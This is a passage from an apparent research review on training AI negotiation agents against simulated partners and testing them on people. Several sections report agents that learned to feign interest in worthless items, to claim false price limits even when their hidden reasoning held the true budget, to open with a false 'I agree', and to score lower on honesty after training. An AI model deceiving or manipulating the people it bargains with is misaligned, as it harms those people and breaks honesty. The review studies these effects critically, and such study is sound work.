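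The competition involved no reinforcement learning, but contestants could test their instructions on simulated opponents and revise them before submitting. This is a manual version of what a training algorithm does, and one contestant found the quirk.

### Weaknesses that people share

People share some of these weaknesses. In 100 price negotiations between copies of GPT-4, Bianchi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the first price and the final one, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. This is anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first number mentioned, and they cite experiments from 1968 and 2001 that found it in human negotiators. In the car sales studied by Cosentino and colleagues, the opening price also predicted the final price much better than either side's priorities did.

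GPT-4 also tended to meet its opponent halfway, as people often do, but it did so even when this made no sense. When the item was worth about ten times as much to the buyer as it had cost the seller, the buyer's counteroffer was higher than the seller's asking price in 41% of negotiations. Small models acting as buyers sometimes follow an offer with a lower one, which *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes as unusual in people.

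People can also fall for false claims. In one dialogue that Lewis and colleagues published, the agent asked for books it had no use for. When it gave them up, the person agreed to let it have both hats. The agent scored 10, the maximum, and the person scored 6. This is a single example, and the person might have accepted the same deal without the pretence.

Friendliness also seems to affect both simulated partners and people. In the competition, agents with warmer instructions closed more deals, although they claimed less in each one. Another 1,550 negotiations paired the agents with 259 people, who rated the experience. Their ratings correlated at 0.54 with those given by language models. The models' ratings are therefore some guide to people's, but they leave about 70% of the variation unexplained.

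A long exchange may tire a person, who might then give in or leave, while a program can continue indefinitely. None of these experiments measured how much fatigue matters, but an agent trained only with programs cannot learn that its partner may lose patience.

A tactic, whether a high opening price or a lie, is more likely to work on people if it exploits a weakness they share with simulated partners. In the table below, "absent" means that people show the weakness much less or not at all.

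| Weakness of simulated partners | In people | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting poor deals instead of leaving | Absent | The same model reached fewer deals with people than with its copy (Lewis and colleagues) |
| Constant politeness and volunteering information | Absent | Comparison with 451 people in customer service (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Revealing one's own minimum price early | Absent | People and small models in the same house sale (Shah and colleagues) |
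| Following an offer with a lower one | Absent | Seen in small models, unusual in people (*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*) |
| Obeying commands hidden in messages | Absent | Depends on how language models process text (Vaccaro and colleagues) |
| Giving the other side what it wants without charging for it | Unknown | No human sellers for comparison (Cosentino and colleagues) |
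| Taking the first offer that arrives | Unknown | No human buyers for comparison (Bansal and colleagues) |
| Giving in to feigned desperation | Unknown | Tested only between language models (Bianchi and colleagues) |
| Anchoring on the first price | Shared | Found in language models and in experiments with people (Bianchi and colleagues) |
| Believing a false show of interest | Shared | A single dialogue with a person (Lewis and colleagues) |

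## What happened when the early trained negotiators met people?

Researchers began testing trained negotiators on people several years before today's language models appeared. The agents of 2014 to 2017 were simple, and one could choose from only ten moves. But experiments that test the same agents on both simulated partners and people are still rare, and several of them date from this period.

### A trading agent learns to mislead its partner

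In the trading game built by Efstathiou and Lemon, the agent needs four wheat and five rocks to win, and its partner needs four wheat and five sheep. Neither can see what the other holds. They trade one unit at a time, and every round the game also randomly gives each player two units of one resource or takes one unit away.

The agent first trained for 1.5 million games against the partner that ignores claims about needs. In 20,000 test games, it won 49.5% and the partner won 45.6%. The researchers then gave the agent three extra moves, "I really need wheat", "I really need rock" and "I really need sheep", and trained it against the gullible partner. This time the agent won 59.2% and the partner 39.8%.

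The agent hardly ever lied to the gullible partner. Over the 20,000 test games, it said it needed rock 87,123 times and wheat 68,974 times, and it did need both to win. It claimed to need sheep only 18 times. The true statements still misled the partner by making it more willing to give away other resources, including sheep, which the partner itself needed. A person who hears "I really need rock" might refuse to give up any rock, but has little reason to give away sheep.

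Efstathiou and Lemon next made it possible for the partner to catch the agent lying. The chance of being caught was one in ten for the first lie and rose with each further lie, until the tenth was certain to be caught. The agent won 53.2% of its games when a partner that caught it refused to trade for the rest of the game, but only 36.1% when being caught meant losing immediately. In the second case, the agent cut back to about one lie per game, nearly always the one about sheep.

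That agent had trained for only 350,000 games. *Reinforcement Learning for Trading Dialogue Agents in Non-Cooperative Negotiations* (Efstathiou, 2016), a doctoral thesis, describes a run of 1.5 million games in which the agent stopped making the statements altogether. It won 49.7% of its games, about as often as the agent that could never make them. With the milder penalty, the agent won 50.9% after longer training and in a larger test, so little of the benefit was left. A simulated partner that detects and punishes manipulation can therefore train an agent to stop using it.

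In these runs, a random draw decided whether the partner noticed, whereas a person is more likely to notice a contradiction. Efstathiou also tested the agent trained with the gullible partner against programs that looked for contradictions, such as asking for wheat and then agreeing to give wheat away. When a contradiction meant losing the game, the agent won less often than it had against the gullible partner.

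### Two small tests on people

Efstathiou then had ten students play against two agents, the manipulative one and a plain one without the extra statements. Each student played three games against each agent without knowing which was which. If draws count as wins for both sides, the manipulative agent won 15 of its 30 games and the plain agent won 16. The students also rated the two as equally difficult.

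Nine of the ten students thought the manipulative agent lied at least some of the time, seven called it confusing, and none worked out which resources it needed. Efstathiou reads the confusion as a sign that the manipulation worked on people. But the students didn't work out the plain agent's needs either, and the manipulative agent did not win more often by confusing them.

Some students stopped trading once they realised that luck alone would win them about half their games, which left the agent few chances to influence them. Students traded even less when they played one another with real cards, so their reluctance to trade with the agent does not necessarily mean that they distrusted it.

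Thirty games per agent are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. If the statements raised the agent's win rate with people by ten percentage points, about as much as they did in simulation, detecting the difference reliably would take roughly 400 games with each agent.

For the second test, 20 students played a trading game based on Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players collect resources to build roads, settlements and cities. The agent made all the offers, and the students could only accept or refuse them. The agent could not make separate statements about its needs, but it misled the other side by asking for resources it did not need and offering resources it did not have.

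In training, the dishonest agent's simulated partner became less willing to give resources the agent asked for and more willing to give resources the agent offered, so the agent could steer it with false offers. Lying barely helped even with this partner. The dishonest agent won 36.2% of its games, and an honest agent trained with the same partner won 35.8%. Both did much better than a fixed set of sensible trading rules, which won 25.3%. The honest agent had learned to offer resources it held and needed, because this made the partner more willing to give it the same resources.

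Each student played a session of four games against the dishonest agent and another against a straightforward agent, which had trained with a partner that accepted every offer. The dishonest agent won 14 of its 20 sessions and the straightforward one won 15. Fourteen students suspected the dishonest agent of lying, and 11 of them lost to it. Efstathiou takes this as strong evidence that the manipulation contributed to their defeat, but the straightforward agent beat people at least as often. The students also reported their suspicions after playing, so losing may have made them suspicious.

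The lies did not discourage the students from trading. Eight accepted more offers from the dishonest agent, five accepted more from the straightforward one, and seven accepted the same number from both. Manipulation made no visible difference with people in either experiment, although both could have missed a modest effect in either direction. Efstathiou estimates that showing an advantage would take hundreds of participants, if not thousands.

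### Trained traders in Settlers of Catan

In *Evaluating Persuasion Strategies and Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for Negotiation Dialogue agents*, Keizer, Guhe and colleagues (2017) tested several trading methods in the full game of Settlers of Catan. Experienced players negotiated trades with the programs in a chat window. Each person played against three copies of the same program, so a person exactly as good as the program should win 25% of the time.

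Four of the five programs made their other moves in the game by the same rules and differed only in how they traded:

| How the program traded | Games | Games that people won |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Hand-written rules with persuasion | 15 | 4 (26.7%) |
| Hand-written rules | 17 | 5 (29.4%) |
| Imitation of human trades | 9 | 4 (44.4%) |

The persuasion consisted of arguments attached to an offer, for example that the trade would give the other player the wheat they needed to build a settlement. The researchers wrote the rules for these arguments by hand, and the arguments gave relevant reasons to accept rather than manipulating the player. Trading is only a small part of winning, and people won seven of their ten games against a fifth program that used the same persuasion but played the rest of the game less well.

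The reinforcement learning trader, which had trained against the imitation program rather than people, did best. In *Strategic Dialogue Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cuayáhuitl, Keizer and Lemon describe how they built such traders. The imitation program had learned from 32 games between people. After about 2,000 training games, a trader won 41.6% of its games against three copies of this program.

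The choice of training partner made little difference. A trader trained only against partners that made random trades still won 39.6% against the imitation partners, so most of what it had learned did not depend on any one partner's habits. The design left few habits to exploit, because the trader could only choose from 70 possible offers, limited to resources it held, and three replies (accept, reject or make a counteroffer). It could not bluff about a final offer or reword a demand.

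This may explain why its skill seemed to carry over to people, but the evidence is thin. One more human win in the 11 games would have raised the human win rate to 27%, just above the 25% expected between equals. Keizer and colleagues warn that they had too few games for strong claims. They also left out games in which the person never negotiated, reducing the number from 73 to 62, so the results would not show whether a program's way of trading had put some people off bargaining altogether.

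### Dividing books, hats and balls

The agents built by Lewis and colleagues at Facebook could write free-form text, so they had many more ways to exploit a partner. In their task, two sides see the same five to seven items and divide them by chatting. Each side has its own hidden values for the books, hats and balls, which add up to 10 points for the whole collection. Some items have value to both sides, so they cannot both score 10. Both score zero if they record different deals at the end or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

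The researchers used reinforcement learning to improve one copy of their imitation model over 4,086 simulated conversations with the original, which stayed fixed. The algorithm compared each score with a running average of earlier scores and gave the most weight to words near the end of a conversation.

The researchers kept the partner fixed so that the agent's messages would not drift away from human language. For the same reason, they followed every four reinforcement learning updates with one update on human dialogues. These measures kept the agent's messages readable, but the partner, being fixed, never learned to resist its tactics.

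The team also improved the agent with look-ahead planning, which they called dialogue rollouts. Before each message, the agent drafts ten candidates. For each, it simulates five complete continuations of the conversation, writing the other side's messages as well as its own. It then sends the candidate with the highest average score.

Planning also depends on a simulated partner, although it does not require reinforcement learning. The agent predicts the other side's replies with the same model it uses to write its own messages, and that model began as the imitation model. If the model predicts that the other side will accept a demand that a real person would reject, the agent will choose that demand. An agent that used both reinforcement learning and planning therefore relied on a simulated partner in training and during every negotiation.

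### The scores with people

Lewis and colleagues tested four versions of the agent on new sets of items, first against the imitation model and then against people recruited online. They told these people their partner was human, and few seemed to realise it was not. The results therefore show how people react to a stubborn partner they believe is human. People might react differently if they knew their partner was a machine.

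| Agent | Score with simulated partner | Deals | Score per deal | Score with people | Deals | Score per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 6.2 | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 7.9 | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 7.9 | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 8.8 | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Scores count a negotiation without a deal as zero. The agent with both improvements was the strongest in simulation, averaging 8.3 points and reaching a deal 94.4% of the time. With people, its average fell by 3.7 points to 4.6, and it reached a deal only 57.2% of the time. The imitation model's score fell by 0.7 points when it met people, which suggests that people were somewhat harder partners for any agent, but this explains only a small part of the 3.7-point drop.

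Most of the drop came from lost deals. If the agent had still earned 8.8 points per deal with people, making fewer deals would alone have cut its average from 8.3 to about 5.0, which accounts for 3.3 of the 3.7 points lost. The remaining 0.4 came from the lower score per deal, which fell from 8.8 to 8.0. Some of the lost deals may be cases in which the two sides recorded different results, but Lewis and colleagues attribute the increase in lost deals largely to the agents' aggressive tactics.

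The strongest agent scored 2.9 points higher than the imitation model in simulation but 0.1 points lower with people, so practically none of the gain carried over (about −3%). The 0.1-point difference doesn't show that the agent had become worse, because it would take thousands of dialogues to distinguish it from chance. At 8.0 points per deal, the agent would have matched the imitation model if it had reached a deal 58.8% of the time instead of 57.2%.

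Planning without reinforcement learning gained 1.9 points in simulation and 0.5 with people, so about a quarter of the gain carried over. Reinforcement learning without planning gained 1.7 points in simulation but lost 0.4 with people.

One of the paper's main claims, that agents trained by reinforcement learning outperformed imitation in negotiations with people, holds only if failed negotiations are excluded. In negotiations that ended in a deal, the agent trained by reinforcement learning averaged 6.4 points and the imitation model 6.2. Across all negotiations, the imitation model scored higher, 4.7 to 4.3. Adding reinforcement learning to the planning agent likewise raised its average score per deal from 7.1 to 8.0 but lowered its overall average from 5.2 to 4.6.

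Comparing scores per deal also favours an agent that drives people away. Those who stay and make a deal may be the people most willing to settle, so the agent's average score per deal would be higher with them than with everyone. The overall score does not have this problem.

People averaged 5.8 points against the imitation model but only 4.2 against the strongest agent. Lewis and colleagues point out that this agent outscored its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2, but it came out ahead because their scores had fallen more than its own.

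People reached deals with this agent less often than with the imitation model, but the deals they did reach were more often efficient. In 82.4% of them, neither side could have gained without the other losing, compared with 66.2% of the deals with the imitation model. The people who reached a deal with the agent averaged 7.1 points, only half a point less than those who reached one with the imitation model.

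The payment may have encouraged people to walk away without a deal. In the original human dialogues, people received a five-cent bonus on top of their fixed pay only for a maximum score. If the same terms applied in the test, someone who could no longer get everything they wanted lost no money by walking away. But pairs of people bargaining on those terms reached a deal 80.1% of the time, so the payment alone cannot explain why the strongest agent reached one only 57.2% of the time.

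### Repeated demands, false agreement and feigned interest

Lewis and colleagues describe three habits of the agents that may have affected people's willingness to accept a deal. One was repeating the same demand in different words. The strongest agent's conversations with people averaged 7.2 turns, compared with 5.3 for the imitation model. Repeated demands worked better on the fixed partner than on people, who often walked away. In 2023, other researchers retrained negotiating agents with more stubborn partners to address this problem.

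Stubbornness sometimes worked on people. In one published dialogue, the agent valued the book at 6 points, the hat at 4 and the three balls at nothing. It asked for the book and the hat. The person refused and offered it everything except the book. The agent replied, "Ok. I will take the book and one hat", repeating its original demand. The person agreed after checking that they would get all the balls. The agent scored 10 and the person 6.

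Much like the "Ok" in that reply, the agent often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it learned this from human conversations, in which people usually write "I agree" near the end and the other side rarely keeps bargaining. A model that has learned this pattern predicts that a message beginning with "I agree" will end the negotiation, even if the rest contains a new demand.

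This tactic seems to work only on a certain kind of partner. The words help with a partner that predicts the next message from such patterns, but a person reads the rest of the sentence and sees that the agent has not agreed to anything. Lewis and colleagues report that people found the habit frustrating, but did not measure how often it led people to leave.

The best-known habit was feigning interest in worthless items in order to concede them later. In AFP's *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), the researchers call this an effective tactic that people use regularly, and say they did not program it. An agent that only imitated the mostly honest people in the original dialogues would seldom do this. Planning and reinforcement learning can both favour the tactic because they select messages by the resulting score rather than by how likely an honest person would be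 to write them.

Feigned interest is hard to distinguish from an ordinary high opening demand. An agent that starts by asking for nearly everything will often ask for items it doesn't value, whether or not it has learned that giving them up later will win a concession. Lewis and colleagues found numerous cases of feigned interest, but they give no figures for how often the tactic succeeded or how often people recognized it.

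The researchers also never tested feigned interest separately from stubbornness. The four agents differed in their whole way of negotiating, so the results cannot show which habit made people leave. Feigned interest may have won better deals while the repeated demands drove people away, or it may have added to their annoyance. Finding out would require comparing two equally stubborn agents, only one of which asks for things it does not want.

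## What do language models learn from bargaining against language models?

The agents that Lewis and colleagues tested on people in 2017 had learned to write from a few thousand short dialogues. A modern language model starts with a far larger repertoire, and can plead poverty, praise the product or invent a limit before anyone trains it to bargain. In 2026, several teams used reinforcement learning to find out which moves earn the most from another language model. None of these studies involved people, so it is still unknown whether the learned tactics work outside simulation. But several teams did test their agents with models or conditions they had not trained on.

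### Learning how far a seller will bend

The cologne buyer is a version of Qwen3-30B, a freely downloadable Alibaba model with about 30 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Liu and colleagues trained it on 802 products from Amazon and kept another 128 for testing. The buyer and seller had six rounds to agree on a price.

The software blocked any sale below the seller's cost. In some negotiations that cost was higher than the buyer's budget, so the buyer's best option was to walk away.

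Before training, the buyer opened close to its budget. Over the first 12 adjustments, its opening offers dropped steeply and its score rose. It also soon stopped exceeding its budget, since each offer over budget lowered its score by a full point. Between adjustments 12 and 20, its offers became too low. The seller kept refusing, the conversations got longer, and the deal rate fell to its lowest point of the run. The zeros from failed negotiations offset the high scores from a few very cheap purchases, so the average score stopped rising.

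Over the next ten adjustments, the buyer opened slightly higher and the deal rate recovered. Then its opening offers fell again, but this time about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal.

Liu and colleagues conclude that by this last phase the buyer had learned to persuade. That is possible, but they did not test the same offers without the words. The buyer may have learned how much to raise each offer to this seller, or how many times the seller refuses before it settles. The deadlock shows that an agent can learn some restraint even from a fixed partner, but it learns only how far it can push that one partner.

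On the 128 test products, the trained buyer scored 0.77 on average. The best untrained model, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, scored 0.40. Both closed 92% of their deals, but the trained buyer took 84% of the surplus in those deals and GPT-5.4 took 44%. The trained buyer had an advantage because it had already bargained with this seller about 30,000 times.

### A false limit costs the agent nothing

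The trained buyer said it could "go no higher" than $30 for the cologne, but its budget was $56. In its hidden reasoning for the same message, it noted that the seller's price of $35 was within that budget and called the $30 offer "a strong pressure point". The model's own text therefore contained the true limit when it wrote the false sentence. The buyer lost no points for the bluff because the score ignores false statements.

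The bluff may not have earned the buyer anything. Two rounds earlier, the seller had said it couldn't go below $30, which was also untrue, since its cost was $23.24. The buyer's offer therefore matched the seller's stated minimum, and a plain "$30?" might have worked just as well. In its reasoning before accepting, the seller mentioned the buyer's cap, but also the profit and the risk of losing the deal.

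*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, contains a similar bluff, this time by the seller. The researchers trained the seller against three copies of the trained buyer, which they no longer updated. The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, and it did not know which buyer had the largest budget. Its score was the share it obtained of the gap between its cost and the list price.

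In the sample transcript, the seller offers a stroller caddy with a list price of $34.99 and a cost of $18.75. It tells one buyer, "I cannot accept less than list price", and another, "I cannot go below $34.99." A few messages later, it accepts $32.50 from the first buyer, who had earlier offered $10.45 and then $18. The sale scores 0.85.

Here the false limit also helps the seller find the richest buyer, because when it quotes everyone the same high price, only a buyer with a large budget can raise its offer to anywhere near that price. The trained seller made 99.5% of its deals with the richest buyer, compared with 38% for GPT-5.1, the best untrained model, and scored 0.58 to GPT-5.1's 0.12. People also have budgets, so this tactic might work on them, but it would fail with anyone who leaves on hearing that the price is fixed.

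The researchers chose both transcripts as illustrations and did not count false statements in either study, so the transcripts don't show how often the trained agents bluff.

### Unfamiliar partners

Liu and colleagues tested whether the buyer's skill depended on its training partner by replacing the seller with GPT-5.4, which the buyer had never bargained against. The scores below are averages that count failed negotiations as zero.

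| Buyer | Score with training seller | Deals | Score with GPT-5.4 as seller | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen3-30B | 0.77 | 92.0% | 0.41 | 75.0% |
| Untrained Qwen3-30B | 0.01 | 73.4% | −0.27 | 60.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.40 | 91.8% | 0.18 | 91.4% |

All three buyers did worse against GPT-5.4 than against the original seller, so GPT-5.4 is simply a tougher seller. Training raised the buyer's score by 0.75 against the original seller and by 0.68 against GPT-5.4, so about 90% of the gain carried over. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the buyer learned transferable strategies rather than just exploiting patterns in its training.

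Much of that 90% comes from the buyer simply learning to stay within budget. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the untrained buyer exceeded its budget in 32% of negotiations, losing one point each time. With the original seller, it did so in 10%. If these cases scored 0, like ordinary failures, training would have added 0.65 points with the original seller and 0.36 with GPT-5.4, so about 55% of the gain would have carried over.

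The paper also reports 0.408 as both the trained buyer's average score and its share of the surplus per deal with GPT-5.4 as the seller. The paper defines the share as covering only successful deals, so the two figures cannot be equal when a quarter of negotiations fail. If the score is correct, the buyer took about 54% of the surplus in each deal. If the share is correct, the score should be about 0.31, and the adjusted carry-over falls to 39%. The buyer's score and share are also close to each other with several other sellers. The researchers probably averaged the share over all negotiations in these tests, which would make the score the correct figure.

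The trained buyer seems to have been too aggressive for its new partner, GPT-5.4. Its deal rate fell by 17 percentage points with this tougher seller, whereas GPT-5.4 as the buyer closed almost as many deals as it had with the original seller. Overspending cannot explain the lost deals, because the trained buyer never exceeded its budget with GPT-5.4. It probably pushed as hard as the original seller would accept, which was too hard for GPT-5.4. Its aggression still helped its score, which was more than twice that of GPT-5.4 as the buyer.

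In three further tests, the researchers told the original seller model to beg, to insult the buyer or to refuse almost every offer. The trained buyer scored 0.70, 0.50 and 0.12. GPT-5.4 scored 0.38 with the begging seller. The paper gives two different figures for GPT-5.4 with each of the other sellers, but both are below the trained buyer's score in each case. All three sellers were the training partner with an extra paragraph of instructions, so they are a weaker test than a different model would be. The trained buyer again lost deals, closing 77% with the begging seller, while GPT-5.4 closed 89%.

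The stroller-caddy seller's deal rate also fell, from 83% to 71%, when Liu and colleagues gave it five buyers instead of three, drew the buyers' budgets at random and let the buyers choose their opening offers without the limits used in training. GPT-5.1's deal rate rose from 68% to 95% under the same changes. The trained seller still scored higher than GPT-5.1, 0.54 to 0.40, but its lead shrank from 0.46 to 0.14.

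Part of the reason is that the new conditions made the task easier. The highest opening offer now came from the richest buyer 64% of the time, so an untrained seller could find that buyer without much searching. The buyers in this test also all came from the same training run, after 50, 60 or 70 adjustments, though the researchers describe them as diverse. The seller had trained against the 60-adjustment version. The test is therefore better evidence of how the seller handles new market conditions than of how it handles new partners.

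### Misleading claims and who believes them

A bluff works only if the other side believes it. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) set out to measure how honest and how credulous language models are when they bargain.

The researchers began with untrained models. Two copies of the same model haggled over cheap goods such as rice, salt or soap. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a message at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's asking price, they traded at the midpoint. The buyer's reservation price (the most it would pay) was always higher than the seller's (the least it would accept), so a trade could always benefit both. The researchers varied who knew the other side's reservation price, and told a party that did not know only the range of possible values.

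Another language model, GPT-5.2, then read each conversation. It knew both reservation prices but did not see the agents' private reasoning. It scored them on these scales:

| Score | Honesty | Credulity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lies outright about its limit | Ignores or questions everything |
| 1 | Misleads without technically lying | Engages, but with distrust |
| 2 | Keeps back information that would hurt it | Weighs claims critically |
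| 3 | Is fairly open about its limit but pursues its own interest | Tends to trust and does not push back |
| 4 | Helps the other side even against its own interest | Trusts the other side even against its own interest |

The next table covers the negotiations in which only the seller knew the other side's limit. Each row is an average over 80 of these negotiations.

| Model | Buyer's share of surplus | Seller's share | Seller's honesty | Buyer's credulity |
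|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 29% | 1.09 | 2.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 28% | 1.04 | 2.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 33% | 1.20 | 2.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 41% | 1.13 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 42% | 1.25 | 2.48 |

The uninformed buyers took most of the surplus, although game theory predicts that the better-informed side will do better. When only the buyer was informed, the sellers took 62% to 68%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed side opened with an ambitious price and the informed side moved towards it. This resembles the anchoring that Bianchi and colleagues found. It also fits the car sales studied by Cosentino and colleagues, where sellers gained nothing from knowing the buyer's priorities.

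The informed sellers misled the buyers and still got the smaller share. The buyers leaned towards trusting them, with credulity scores between "weighs claims critically" and "tends to trust", but did not pay high prices.

In the published conversations, a model's words and its offers can be only loosely connected. After a buyer offered $1.40 for bananas, a GPT-5.2 seller truthfully said that $1.20 was its "bare-minimum" but asked for $1.65. The buyer then raised its offer to $1.55, and they traded at that price. In another conversation, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller whose limit for a loaf of bread was $1.32 said it couldn't go below $2.30, and sold the loaf for exactly that. The lie may have helped, but the banana buyer also raised its offer after the seller told the truth.

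When neither side knew the other's limit, the OpenAI and Anthropic models became more sceptical, with credulity scores between 1.44 and 1.89. All these scores depend on one language model's judgement, and the researchers did not check them against human ratings. The scores measure how models treat other models, and people may be more or less trusting.

### More profit, lower honesty scores

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with its private reasoning switched off. In each run, either the buyer or the seller learned while its untrained opponent stayed fixed. The learning side knew the other's limit, and its reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. The researchers used two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, which limit the size of each adjustment in different ways.

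They compared each trained agent with its untrained version on the same products and reservation prices. Changes in price and in the agent's own gain are fractions of the surplus, and changes in honesty are points on the scale from 0 to 4:

| Trained side | Algorithm | Price | Own gain | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
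| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

After training, all four agents earned more, and the judge rated them less honest. The training algorithm strengthened this effect by ranking 16 attempts for each product and learning from the ranks instead of the scores, so a slightly better price could count as much as a much better one. Buyers trained without the ranking lowered prices somewhat less. Honesty fell by 0.30 with GRPO and by 0.18 with CISPO.

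The seller trained with CISPO closed deals at an average price slightly above the most the buyer should have paid, and the buyer's average gain fell from 63% of the surplus to −3%. Liu and colleagues had blocked the equivalent error by their seller, but nothing in the simulation stopped a buyer from paying too much, and the seller learned to exploit this during training. A shopper who can get the same rice for less elsewhere has little reason to overpay, so the seller's profit from overpayment would probably disappear with people.

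This seller also closed 28 percentage points fewer deals than its untrained version, so its own gain rose by much less than the price. In other conditions, the lost deals cost more than the higher prices brought in. When neither side knew the other's limit, the sellers trained with GRPO and CISPO raised prices by almost half the surplus in the deals they closed, but their own average gain fell by 0.10 and 0.28, respectively. The buyer was the same untrained model throughout, and a change in what each side knew was enough to make a way of bargaining that had raised the seller's gain lower it instead.

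### Pressure on price or lies?

The trained agents earned more, but their messages hardly changed, so more lying does not seem to explain the gain. In one negotiation over a bag of salt, the untrained seller wrote that it was happy to offer a fair price and asked for $5.50. A seller from a run that trained both sides together wrote that it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties" and asked for $7.00. That seller and its buyer traded at $6.50, although the buyer's maximum was $6.17.

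The judge gave the untrained seller 2 for honesty and the trained seller 0, the score for an outright lie about its limit. But the paper includes only the trained seller's opening message, which makes no claim about a limit. The seller may have lied in the second round, which the judge also read, or the judge may have treated an extreme price as dishonest.

Other results raise doubts about what the judge was measuring. When an untrained seller faced the buyer trained with CISPO, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.10 to 0.12 in two conditions. An untrained buyer scored 0.46 higher for credulity when it faced the seller trained with GRPO. A model can behave differently when its partner bargains harder, but if the judge partly infers honesty and trust from the prices, harder offers alone will make one side look less honest and the other more gullible.

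Miceli-Barone and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from the offers and that the language stays bland. The trained agents' profit may therefore come more from pressure on price than from lies. One could test this by pairing a trained agent's offers with an untrained agent's messages, then an untrained agent's offers with a trained agent's messages, and comparing the profits.

What the models learn affects how people would respond. A shopper can see that $7.00 is a lot for a bag of salt and compare it with another shop's price, but can't check a seller's claim about its costs.

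### Hard openings in a tournament

Language models can press each other on price without losing many deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran a tournament in which each of five untrained models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 products, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The models sent prices through a separate channel from messages, so it was always clear what counted as an offer.

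As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It took 77% of the surplus, more than any other seller, and had the highest deal rate, 95.6%. After its high opening, it lowered its price quickly, giving up more of its remaining margin per round than the other sellers. This differs from the repeated demands that drove people away in the experiment by Lewis and colleagues.

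Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer, but it had the lowest share of the surplus (24%) and the lowest rate of closed deals (86%) among buyers. Since the five models differ in many ways, the tournament can't show that their opening offers or concessions caused these results.

A third of the negotiations had no surplus, so both sides should have walked away. But with o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%, and o3 itself in none. Some models therefore give in to pressure that others resist, and an agent trained only with GPT-4.1 could learn to rely on its partner giving in.

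Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) almost certainly reports on the same tournament, so it should not count as separate evidence. It does not name the researchers or the models, but it describes the same number of negotiations, also among five leading models, and four of the tournament's five researchers work at Yale.

### When training makes an agent softer

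Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, then trained with reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 as a fixed partner. The researchers tested them against GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, which was not used in training.

Imitation made the models much tougher bargainers. As a buyer, the smaller model raised its share of the surplus from 22% to 41% against GPT-4.1 and from 11% to 36% against o3-mini. Neither partner had taken part in the conversations the model imitated, so the improvement did not depend on a familiar opponent. But the larger model, as a seller, reached a deal in only 49% of its negotiations with GPT-4.1, down from 97%.

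Reinforcement learning then undid most of this, leaving almost no gain to carry over to a new partner. The larger seller closed 99% of its deals again, and its share fell back to 40%, almost exactly where it had started. The smaller buyer's share returned to 20% with GPT-4.1 and 12% with o3-mini.

The researchers blame the scoring. Walking away always scored 0 on price, whereas a deal might score more, so the algorithm favoured closing deals. But walking away also scored 0 in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where the buyer ended up bargaining harder than before. The partner may explain part of the difference. After imitation, the larger seller reached a deal with GPT-4.1 only 49% of the time. Sellers at this stage took between 51% and 68% of the surplus per deal, depending on the product's price, which comes to at most 34% overall at that deal rate. Softening its approach to this partner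 raised the seller's share to 40%.

The same argument doesn't work for the smaller seller. Imitation had nearly doubled its share with GPT-4.1, from 33% to 61%, and lowered its deal rate by only about ten percentage points. The seller lost more by giving up that share than it could gain from extra deals. Price may have carried too little weight in the score, since up to 1.5 of the 2.5 available points rewarded valid commands and consistent offers.

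The smaller seller also became more likely to sell at a loss. In negotiations without a surplus, it did so at most 0.5% of the time after imitation. After reinforcement learning, the rate rose to 4% with GPT-4.1 and 6.5% with o3-mini. The scoring gave a loss-making sale the same credit for price as walking away, so the seller had little reason to learn when to refuse.

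## Which training partners prepare an agent for people?

The most direct way to compare training partners is to train the same agent with each one and have people negotiate with every version, but researchers have rarely done this. Most comparisons test the agents against another program, and the few that involve people use either small games or tasks without bargaining.

### A partner that refuses to give in

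In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) directly tested the effect of training partners, using the 2017 game of books, hats and balls. They wanted to stop trained agents from driving people away, as those of Lewis and colleagues had, and blamed the agreeable imitation model the agents trained against. In one simulated dialogue, this model accepts a split that gives it two books worth nothing to it, and scores zero.

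They began by training two agents against the imitation model, which stayed fixed. The selfish agent's score was its own points. The fair agent lost points for any inequality:

fair score = own points − 0.75 × difference between the two sides' points

Under this formula, a deal worth 9 points to the agent and 5 to its partner gets a score of 6, while a deal worth 7 points to each gets a score of 7.

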